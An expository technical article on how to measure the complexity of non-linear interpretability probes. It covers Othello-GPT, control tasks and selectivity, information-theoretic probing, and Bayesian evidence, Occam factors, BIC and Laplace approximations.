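# Bayesian neural networks for measuring the complexity of non-linear probes

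## Probes, their complexity, and Bayesian neural networks

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or the colour of the disc on one square of a game board. When the probe predicts the property well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the network represents it. Much of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, relies on such inferences.

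A probe that is flexible enough can learn the property by itself, in which case its success is weak evidence for any claim about the probed network. Interpreting a probe's score therefore requires a measure of the probe's complexity, and there is no agreed measure for non-linear probes. One candidate comes from Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over the weights instead of single values.

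### Training a probe

The researcher freezes the network's weights and runs inputs through the network. At a chosen layer, each input produces a vector of activations, $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$, called the representation. The researcher pairs each representation with a label $y$ for the property and trains the probe to predict the labels by minimizing the cross-entropy $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i)$. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out examples.

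The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per class, so each class corresponds to a single direction in the space of activations, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer adds a non-linear step:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h)\big)$$

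Here $g$ is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a representation of 512 numbers and a property with three classes, the linear probe has 1,536 weights, leaving biases aside, and an MLP with 64 hidden units has 32,960. But the kind of function matters more than the number of weights, because a hidden layer can in effect multiply features, while a linear probe can only add them up.

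### Othello-GPT

The best-known illustration is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained an eight-layer language model on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The model, Othello-GPT, was given only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules. After it was trained on 20 million synthetic games, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

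Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, hardly better than the 27 to 29 per cent on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, against 26.2 per cent on the random copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. They supported this with interventions in which they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as holding a different disc. These adjustments let them steer the network's move predictions.

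A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes did very well by the fourth layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that linear probes reach 62 to 75 per cent accuracy at telling black from white, compared with 99 per cent at telling mine from yours.

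A little arithmetic shows why the earlier result needed a hidden layer. Let $a$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The colour of the disc is then the product $ap$, with $+1$ for black. No linear function of $a$ and $p$ equals this product, but two hidden units suffice:

$$ap = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-p) - 1$$

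If the network represents $a$ and $p$ separately, an MLP probe can therefore do the multiplication itself and predict the colour perfectly, even though the network never computes it.

The flexible MLP probe detected information about the board that training had put into the activations, since a probe with the same architecture failed on the random copy. But its success did not establish what form that information took. The network could have stored the disc colours themselves or only the information needed to work them out, which in the limiting case is the input itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that when a representation loses nothing from the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task the researcher sets, given enough labelled examples.

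Even a linear probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) rescores the Othello probes against a floor, the accuracy a predictor can reach if it knows who placed each disc but never simulates a flip. The linear black-and-white probe's accuracy of 0.74 is below the floor of 0.80, so disc placement alone accounts for it. The linear mine-and-yours probe, at 0.99, recovers 92 per cent of the distance between its floor and a perfect score. Garg's own non-linear probe on black and white recovered 45 per cent, which implies an accuracy near 0.89, well below what Li and colleagues had reported for theirs. The set-ups may differ in several ways, but the discrepancy suggests that a non-linear probe's score can depend heavily on the details of its training.

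### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring a probe's capacity to learn by training it on a control task that the probed model could not have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every context. A probe can score well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

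They ran the comparison on representations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model that gives a word a different vector in each context.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

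The large MLP gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the arbitrary one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not improve selectivity here. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units improved it a great deal and barely reduced accuracy.

The results were less clear on Hewitt and Liang's second task, in which the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, had an accuracy of 89.0 and a selectivity of 6.6, while an MLP with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 92.3 and a selectivity of −0.7. Even after they tuned every probe for selectivity, a two-layer MLP remained the most accurate, and they inferred that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo. Selectivity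 comes with no rule for weighing it against accuracy, so when the two conflict, researchers must use their own judgment to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Random representations that score like trained ones

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network applied to ELMo's context-free word vectors. An MLP probe tagged parts of speech with 97.1 per cent accuracy from this random network and 97.0 per cent from ELMo's trained second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training on billions of words had added nothing. But selectivity was 1.6 for the random network and 8.8 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang took this to suggest that probes on the random network rely on word identity, which random layers largely preserve.

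Linear probes have this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares linear probes on the language model BERT with the same probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of it. When the probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from a small Pythia language model. The word embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and adding random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

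These results show that a simple probe's score does not necessarily reflect what the network learned. They do not show that BERT lacks information about parts of speech, much of which is already linearly available in the word embeddings. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show that if one cares only about what very simple probes can extract, the best representation is a one-hot code, a vector that records only which word is present. Random vectors also almost always beat BERT by that standard. Pimentel and colleagues call this result nonsensical and take it as proof that simplicity cannot be the only criterion.

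### The case for the most powerful probe

Others have argued that restraining the probe is a mistake from the start. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the drop in uncertainty about $T$ once $R$ is known. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

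$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known, and $H_q$ is the cross-entropy of the probe's predictions. The bound is lower than the true mutual information by exactly the average divergence between the probe's predicted distribution and the true one. A better probe shrinks that gap, so a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, asking whether $R$ encodes the property or the probe has "just learned the task" is a false dichotomy, because $R$ containing the information means that a probe can learn the task from it.

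They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that has no learned parameters and returns the label seen in training. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, yet memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example in which selectivity is misleading. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the premise that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels, because a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the control task easier.

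The information-theoretic argument is valid, but it limits what probing can reveal about a representation. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one can recover the sentence from its vectors, which must then hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that a perfect probe would give insight into language but none into the representation. In their experiments, estimates of part-of-speech information from BERT exceeded those from fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in only five of eleven languages. For Turkish the estimated gain was −4.2 per cent, although the true gain cannot be negative. They attribute the negative figures to probes having to learn from a limited training set. How readily a probe can extract the information therefore clearly matters in practice.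 Pimentel and colleagues urge others to define this "ease of extraction" rigorously but do not attempt it themselves.

That seems the right way to divide the dispute. If the question is how much information a representation contains, there is no reason to limit the probe's complexity. But most people who use probes want to know what the network has already computed and made easy to use, and answering that requires penalizing complex probes.

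### Measures of complexity without an explicit prior

Several measures of a probe's complexity do not use a prior, which is a distribution over the probe's possible weights specified before training on the labels. Each leaves something for the researcher to choose.

The bluntest restriction is to allow only linear probes. The result then depends on how the researcher words the labels, as the Othello case showed. Linear probes also miss properties that networks store in curved form. Lee and colleagues list several: days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, numbers along a spiral in Llama 3 8B, and token positions in nested shells in a recurrent network. Linear probes can also memorise, as Hewitt and Liang's did when it reached 71.2 per cent accuracy on arbitrary labels.

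Parameters can be counted for every architecture, but their number is evidently a poor guide to how much of a probe's flexibility training uses. In Hewitt and Liang's dependency experiment, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised an MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 without removing any parameters.

The rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses, is a finer measure for linear probes. A related measure, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values and varies smoothly, while rank changes in steps. Neither gives a common scale for linear probes and MLPs. The nuclear norm also depends on the units of the activations. If every activation is multiplied by ten, a probe with weights a tenth as large makes identical predictions, but its nuclear norm is a tenth as large. Some later proposals, such as coordinate-stable polynomial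 probes, try to reduce this kind of dependence.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues used memorisation capacity to measure complexity across all architectures. They shuffled the labels across individual word occurrences, trained the probe on the shuffled data, and took its accuracy on this training set as its complexity. In a second version, they also shuffled the words of the text. They trained 50 MLPs per language, task and representation, with zero to five hidden layers, and plotted real accuracy against complexity. They summarised each representation by the area under the curve formed by the Pareto-optimal probes, those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For full dependency parsing in English, this area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors, a much more believable ordering than the one simplicity alone had produced.

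Measuring memorisation capacity still requires researchers to choose what to shuffle and how long to train. The measure also describes an architecture and its training settings, not the function the probe learned. An MLP that learns an almost linear function on the real task receives the same complexity as one that learns a complicated function, provided both started from the same settings. The area under the curve still doesn't determine how much to penalise any single probe for its complexity.

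A measure that expressed the complexity of the learned function in the same units as the probe's errors would avoid this problem. Voita and Titov tried to provide one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They score a probe by codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed for the probe itself. Codelength doesn't require the tuning that selectivity does. *Pareto Probing* describes Bayesian neural networks as the natural way to extend this idea to non-linear probes, but also warns that the results depend on the prior and that one can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes.

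### Selectivity on recent language models

The original results are for ELMo and BERT, which are now old models. Newer studies find broadly the same pattern in models with billions of parameters, with one exception.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They used a regularised linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units to predict a word's inflection (past tense, plural and so on) and its lexeme (the base form that *walk* and *walked* share). Selectivity for inflection was 0.4 to 0.6 throughout the layers. For lexemes it stayed close to zero, even where accuracy was high. On average the MLP was less selective than the linear probe for both properties, even though it predicted lexemes more accurately. Li and Subramani attribute the additional accuracy partly to memorisation.

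The lexeme result is somewhat suspect. A word's lexeme is almost a fixed function of its spelling, as is the arbitrary label in a control task. Because the two tasks are so similar, a probe would have low selectivity for lexemes regardless of what the network did.

The exception is *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which studies whether a model's written reasoning matches what it already believes. An attention probe, which weighs activations from many tokens at once, predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 87.98 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.85 per cent for a linear probe. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24 per cent, so the more flexible probe easily passed its control. But the control may have been weak, because if each question received its own random label, nothing a probe memorised would carry over to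 new questions, and no probe could beat chance on them, whatever its capacity. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by tying labels to words that recur in the test set. The attention probe also receives more input than the linear one, so flexibility alone may not explain the gap.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to the shortcut its probes are most likely to use. The probes take hidden states from a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and predict whether patching each state into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The study measures selectivity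 in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, with means of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes use more than position. It does not measure their complexity in general, because each control tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect.

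### Bayesian neural networks

Training gives every probe described so far a single number for each weight. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight instead has a probability distribution, which training updates. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Goan and Fookes, 2020) describes the components of this approach, which apply directly to a probe. Here $w$ denotes all the probe's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ denotes the labels, with the representations taken as given.

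The prior is the distribution over weights before the probe meets any labels. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(w;\, 0,\, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small $\sigma$ makes large weights improbable from the outset. The likelihood is the probability that a probe with particular weights gives to the labels that actually occurred:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid h_i, w)$$

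Each factor is the softmax output of an ordinary probe, so maximising this product is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the labels are in:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Weights have a high posterior probability if they fit the labels well and had a high prior probability. To predict a new label, the Bayesian probe averages the predictions of all possible weights, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability.

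Goan and Fookes concede that a meaningful prior is hard to specify, because nobody knows what a given weight in a neural network should be. The zero-centred Gaussian rests on little more than the observation that trained networks tend to have small weights. This may be tolerable for prediction, since with enough data the likelihood usually dominates. The choice of prior matters more for measuring complexity, because the measurement comes from the evidence $p(\mathcal{D})$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, which averages the likelihood over the whole prior. For a probe with a hidden layer, that average generally has no closed form and has to be approximated.

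## How a prior over weights becomes a complexity penalty

The evidence is the likelihood integrated over the prior:

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence, or marginal likelihood, as the probability of generating the data set from weights drawn at random from the prior. For a probe, this means drawing one set of weights, running the untrained probe on every representation, and sampling a label from each prediction. The evidence is the probability that all the sampled labels match the real ones. Because the weights come from the prior rather than from training, a few settings that predict the labels very well add little to the evidence if the prior rarely produces them.

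*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) computes the evidence for each pair of representation and probe specification. The specification includes the probe's architecture and its prior, so two MLPs with the same architecture but different priors count as different probes. A researcher can hold the specification fixed and compare representations, or hold the representation fixed and test whether a hidden layer improves the fit enough to justify its added complexity.

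### Spreading probability over labellings

Suppose a data set has ten examples with binary labels, so there are 1,024 possible labellings. With the representations fixed, a probe's evidence for all these labellings must add up to one. A very flexible probe that spreads its probability evenly gives each labelling evidence of 1/1,024. A more constrained probe that can produce only 16 labellings, all equally often, gives each of them 1/16. Both probes can fit any of those 16 perfectly, but if the real labels are among them, the constrained probe's evidence is 64 times higher. If they are not, its evidence is zero and the flexible probe's is higher.

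*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) explains that Bayesian comparison needs no separate term for complexity because a more powerful model can predict a greater variety of data sets, so it has to predict each one less strongly. *A Note on the Evidence and Bayesian Occam's Razor* shows this trade-off with four classifiers on small sets of labelled points. Labellings that need a boundary away from the origin favour the classifier with a bias weight, which can shift its boundary. The uniform model, which ignores the inputs, has the highest evidence for a labelling that no sharp straight boundary fits well.

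The penalty depends on the spread of functions that the prior produces, not on the number of weights. Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin, $w_1 x$, with a polynomial of degree 100, giving every coefficient a standard Gaussian prior. Both can match data that lie on such a line, but the polynomial's prior hardly ever generates such data. If the prior instead made the coefficients of the higher-degree terms tiny, the polynomial would behave almost like the line and incur little extra penalty.

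A model at the other extreme has a prior that allows only the labelling that occurred, so its evidence is 1, the highest possible. MacKay, following E. T. Jaynes, calls this the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. He replies that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which deserves a correspondingly tiny prior probability. In probing, a prior built with knowledge of the labels can make the complexity penalty disappear.

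### Expected fit minus divergence from the prior

Bayes' theorem can be rearranged so that the evidence stands alone:

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}$$

The left side does not contain $w$, so the right side has the same value at every setting of the weights. Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives the second form of the evidence:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

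The first term is the fit to the labels, averaged over the weights that remain plausible after training. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The identity is exact and is not specific to neural networks. *Bayesian selection for coarse-grained models of liquid water* derives it to choose between physical models. Zeidman, Friston and Parr (2023), in *A primer on Variational Laplace (VL)*, call the two terms accuracy and complexity. They also show that replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution turns the right side into a lower bound on the left. Variational codes are based on this bound.

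Unlike memorisation capacity, the divergence depends on what the probe learned from the real labels. If a weight's posterior is the same as its prior and independent of the other weights, that weight adds nothing to the divergence. An MLP that needs only a few of its hidden units can therefore have a small penalty, while the same MLP trained on arbitrary labels can have a large one.

### Predicting each label from the earlier ones

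The third form comes from the chain rule of probability:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i, y_{1:i-1}, h_{1:i-1})$$

The probe predicts the first label from the prior alone, updates its posterior, predicts the second label, and so on. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) stress that the total is the same for any ordering of the examples. They also prove that the total equals a cross-validation score averaged over all splits for each held-out set size, then summed over all sizes.

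A flexible probe is penalized through its poor early predictions, without a separate complexity term. Its prior includes weights for almost every labelling, so it needs more labels to rule most of them out. Ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't reflect this penalty because it is measured only after training.

The early predictions strongly affect the evidence. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in the cross-validation sum come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5 per cent of the data. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, a model with a diffuse prior can therefore have low evidence even if it learns quickly and then predicts well. This is a valid objection to using the evidence to forecast how well a trained probe will generalise, but it matters less when measuring how much the probe had to learn from the labels, because that measure should include the early mistakes.

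### The Occam factor

The rearranged theorem also holds at the peak of the posterior, $\hat{w}$. If the posterior for a single weight is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, its density at the peak is $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,s)$, and so

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat{w}) \times p(\hat{w})\,\sqrt{2\pi}\,s$$

MacKay calls the second factor the Occam factor, a name he takes from Stephen Gull. If the prior is flat over a range $\Delta_0 w$ and the posterior has width $\Delta w$, the factor is $\Delta w / \Delta_0 w$. He interprets a model as a number of distinguishable submodels, only one of which remains once the data arrive. If the labels narrow a weight to a tenth of its original range, the Occam factor is 1/10 and the penalty is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For a hundred independent weights narrowed to the same degree, the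 penalty is 230 nats.

A weight that must be set precisely adds more to the complexity penalty than one that works over a broad range. More labels usually narrow the posterior, so the penalty grows with the data set. MacKay points out that the Occam factor is unrelated to how long a probe takes to run.

In an MLP probe, hidden units can swap places without changing any prediction. A posterior over 64 distinct hidden units therefore has $64!$ equivalent peaks. MacKay handles such cases by multiplying the estimate from one peak by the number of copies. Omitting this factor would overstate the probe's penalty by up to $\ln 64!$, about 205 nats.

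### From evidence to bits

A sender and a receiver who agree on a probability distribution can encode an outcome of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If both have the representations and agree on the probe's architecture and prior, the labels therefore cost

$$L(\mathcal{D}) = -\log_2 p(\mathcal{D})$$

This is the kind of codelength that Voita and Titov wanted for probes. Unlike in the most obvious construction, the sender never transmits a chosen set of weights, because the receiver can update the same posterior after each label, as in the sequential form. The total already includes the bits needed to learn the probe.

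One nat is 1.44 bits. Sending a thousand balanced binary labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a linear probe reduces the total to 420 bits and an MLP reduces it to 400, the hidden layer's better fit saves 20 bits more than its extra complexity adds. Errors and complexity are both measured in bits and can be added, unlike accuracy and selectivity. MacKay saw no advantage in the language of description length and recommended approximating the evidence directly. For probing, though, bits are practical because they provide an obvious baseline, the number needed to send the labels without a probe.

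### One extra weight

The integral does have a closed form for a linear probe that predicts a number with Gaussian noise. Suppose such a probe gains one weight $w$ on a new feature $x$ while everything else about it stays fixed. There are $n = 100$ examples, the feature has mean square 1, the noise has variance 1, and the least-squares estimate of the weight is 0.3. Relative to $w = 0$, the log likelihood is

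$$n\left(0.3\,w - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2\right)$$

which reaches 4.5 nats at $w = 0.3$. By maximum likelihood, then, the weight is worth 4.5 nats. Under the prior $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, t^2)$, multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior and integrating over $w$ gives the log ratio of the evidence with the weight to the evidence without it:

$$4.5\,\frac{n t^2}{1 + n t^2} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + n t^2\right)$$

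At $t = 1$ the first term is 4.46 nats and the second is 2.31, so the penalty for the weight cancels more than half of the apparent improvement. The net gain is 2.15 nats, or 3.1 bits, so the labels are about 8.6 times as probable with the weight as without it.

If least squares had given a smaller estimate of 0.1, one standard error from zero, the fit term would be 0.50 nats and including the weight would lower the evidence by 1.81 nats. At this prior width, including the weight leaves the evidence unchanged when the estimate is about 0.22, slightly more than two standard errors from zero.

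The three forms of the evidence agree on the total but not on how to divide it. The posterior here has mean 0.297 and standard deviation 0.0995, which gives the following figures in nats, with small discrepancies from rounding:

| Division of the log evidence ratio | Fit | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the formula above | 4.46 | 2.31 | 2.15 |
| Fit at the posterior peak, Occam factor | 4.50 | 2.35 | 2.15 |
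| Average fit over the posterior, KL divergence | 4.00 | 1.86 | 2.15 |

The KL divergence is the smallest of these penalties because the average fit already includes some of the penalty for uncertainty about the weight. Anyone who reports a Bayesian probe's complexity as a single number should therefore say which penalty it is.

In the sequential form, most of the penalty comes from the early labels. Suppose the feature is always $+1$ or $-1$. After $i-1$ labels the variance of the weight is $1/i$, so the variance of the next prediction is $(i+1)/i$ instead of 1. This extra variance adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{i+1}{i}$ nats to the penalty. Over 100 labels the total is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 101$, the same 2.31 nats as before. The first ten labels contribute 1.20 nats and the last fifty contribute 0.34.

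Fong and Holmes report a similar experiment with simulated data. They drew 100 points from a line with slope 0.5 and noise variance 1, then fitted a constant, a line and a quadratic, with a prior variance of 1 on the slope and the quadratic coefficient. The log evidence was −158.82 for the constant, −156.26 for the line and −157.80 for the quadratic. Adding the slope raised the log evidence by 2.56 nats, and adding the unnecessary quadratic term lowered it by 1.54 nats, even though a quadratic can always fit at least as closely as a line.

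### Why weight decay is not enough

Weight decay also follows from a Gaussian prior, so it is easy to assume that a probe trained with it has already paid for its complexity. It minimises

$$-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. The minimum is the peak of the posterior, a single best setting of the weights. The evidence depends on the whole posterior, including its width.

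In the one-weight example with $t = 1$, weight decay shrinks the estimate from 0.3 to 0.297, and its objective improves by 4.46 nats compared with leaving the weight out. This improvement is the first term of the evidence ratio. The objective omits the second term, a penalty of 2.31 nats for narrowing the weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.0995. Without that term, adding a weight can never make the optimised objective worse, because the probe can always set the weight to zero and incur no penalty. A researcher therefore cannot use this objective to detect that a probe is too flexible.

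Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, make the same criticism in terms of codes. Weight decay corresponds to encoding every weight with the same high precision. Large weights take more bits because they are less probable under the prior, but a weight that could be rounded off without harming the predictions takes as many bits as an equally large one that has to be exact. They call this "a terrible waste of bits". In their alternative, each weight has a Gaussian distribution whose width is adjusted during training, and its description length is the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior. Imprecise weights then take few bits, though the noise in them worsens the fit.

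Weight decay can still be useful for probing, as Hewitt and Liang's dependency experiment showed. But it limits what the probe learns without measuring it, and the researcher has to choose the strength of the decay, which amounts to choosing the width of the prior.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a shortcut that needs neither an explicit prior nor an integral. On the scale of the log evidence, it is

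$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat{w}_{\mathrm{ML}}) - \frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

where $\hat{w}_{\mathrm{ML}}$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $k$ the number of weights. For the extra weight it gives $4.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 100 = 2.20$ nats, very close to the exact 2.15. The closeness owes something to the choice of $t = 1$. For large $n$ the exact penalty is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n + \ln t$, and BIC drops the second part, which happens to be zero here but would not be at other prior widths.

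BIC can fail badly for MLP probes. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020) note in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* that its penalty is the same for every parameter, whereas a prior can treat parameters differently. The MLP described earlier has 64 hidden units and 32,960 weights. With 10,000 labelled examples in three classes, BIC's penalty is 4.6 nats per weight, or about 219,000 bits in total. Sending the labels without a probe takes at most 15,850 bits, so BIC would reject this MLP even if it predicted every label perfectly. The linear probe has 1,536 weights and a penalty of about 10,200 bits, so BIC could still favour it over no probe if it predicted the labels well enough.

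The BIC approximation fails for neural probes because they violate its assumptions. *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty* states that BIC approaches the log evidence when the likelihood is non-singular and roughly Gaussian around its maximum. "Non-singular" means, roughly, that every small change to the weights changes the predictions. In a ReLU probe without biases, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the predictions unchanged. If the weights out of a unit are all zero, changing the weights into it also has no effect.

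Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend description length to such models. They prove that there is a code, which first sends a choice of distribution and then the data, whose cost above the ideal is

$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the error tolerance tightens, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. For a regular model, $\lambda$ is $k/2$, which gives the BIC penalty. If two weights affect the predictions only through their product, $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1, so to leading order the pair adds the same penalty as a single weight. Urdshals and colleagues also estimated the learning coefficient for Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that models with larger estimates tended to be less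 compressible. They studied whole language models, but the same argument against measuring complexity by counting weights applies to probes.

### Where the method came from

Harold Jeffreys laid the foundations of Bayesian model comparison in 1939. According to MacKay, Jeffreys applied it in geophysics to questions such as whether the data justify one additional parameter, as in the one-weight example. The earliest work that Goan and Fookes count as a Bayesian neural network put a prior on the weights but included no method for computing the evidence.

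MacKay, building on work by Gull and John Skilling, developed a practical method in 1992. In a companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, he applied it to networks with hidden layers and found that the evidence correlated well with generalisation for models "well matched to a problem". That qualification matters for probes because a meaningful prior is hard to specify. Hinton and van Camp published their description-length version in 1993. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the coding argument behind it to Wallace's 1990 work.

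*Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1996) examines the functions that priors over weights imply and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods, to compute with them. In the thesis on which the book is based, Neal obtained good results on small data sets with large networks, using priors designed to approach a limit as the network grows. He concluded that a Bayesian need not limit a network's complexity to match the amount of data. If that holds for probes, the prior over the weights may matter much more than the number of hidden units.

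## The Laplace approximation and evidence-based probing

Researchers have to approximate the evidence except in simple cases, such as linear probes with Gaussian noise. The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used for his neural networks in 1992, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. It requires only a trained probe and the curvature of the training objective. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used it to score probes on 28 tasks.

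### From the posterior peak to the evidence

Training with weight decay moves the probe's weights towards a peak of the posterior, $\hat{w}$. The slope there is zero, so close to the peak the logarithm of likelihood times prior falls off quadratically:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat{w})\,p(\hat{w}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top H\,(w-\hat{w})$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log of that product. Integrating over all $P$ weights gives the Laplace estimate:

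$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat{w}) + \log p(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{P}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H$$

The last three terms are the log of the Occam factor, extended from one weight to many.

With a Gaussian prior the estimate becomes easier to read. Let $\delta = 1/\sigma^2$ be the prior's precision, which is also the strength of the weight decay, and let $\kappa_i$ be the eigenvalues of the likelihood's part of the Hessian. Then

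$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat{w}) - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\kappa_i}{\delta}\right)$$

The first two terms are the objective that weight decay already maximises, and the sum is the penalty it omits. A direction that the labels do not constrain has $\kappa_i = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum. In the one-weight example of the previous section, $\kappa$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 1, so the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 101$, or 2.31 nats. This figure is exact because the posterior in that example is Gaussian.

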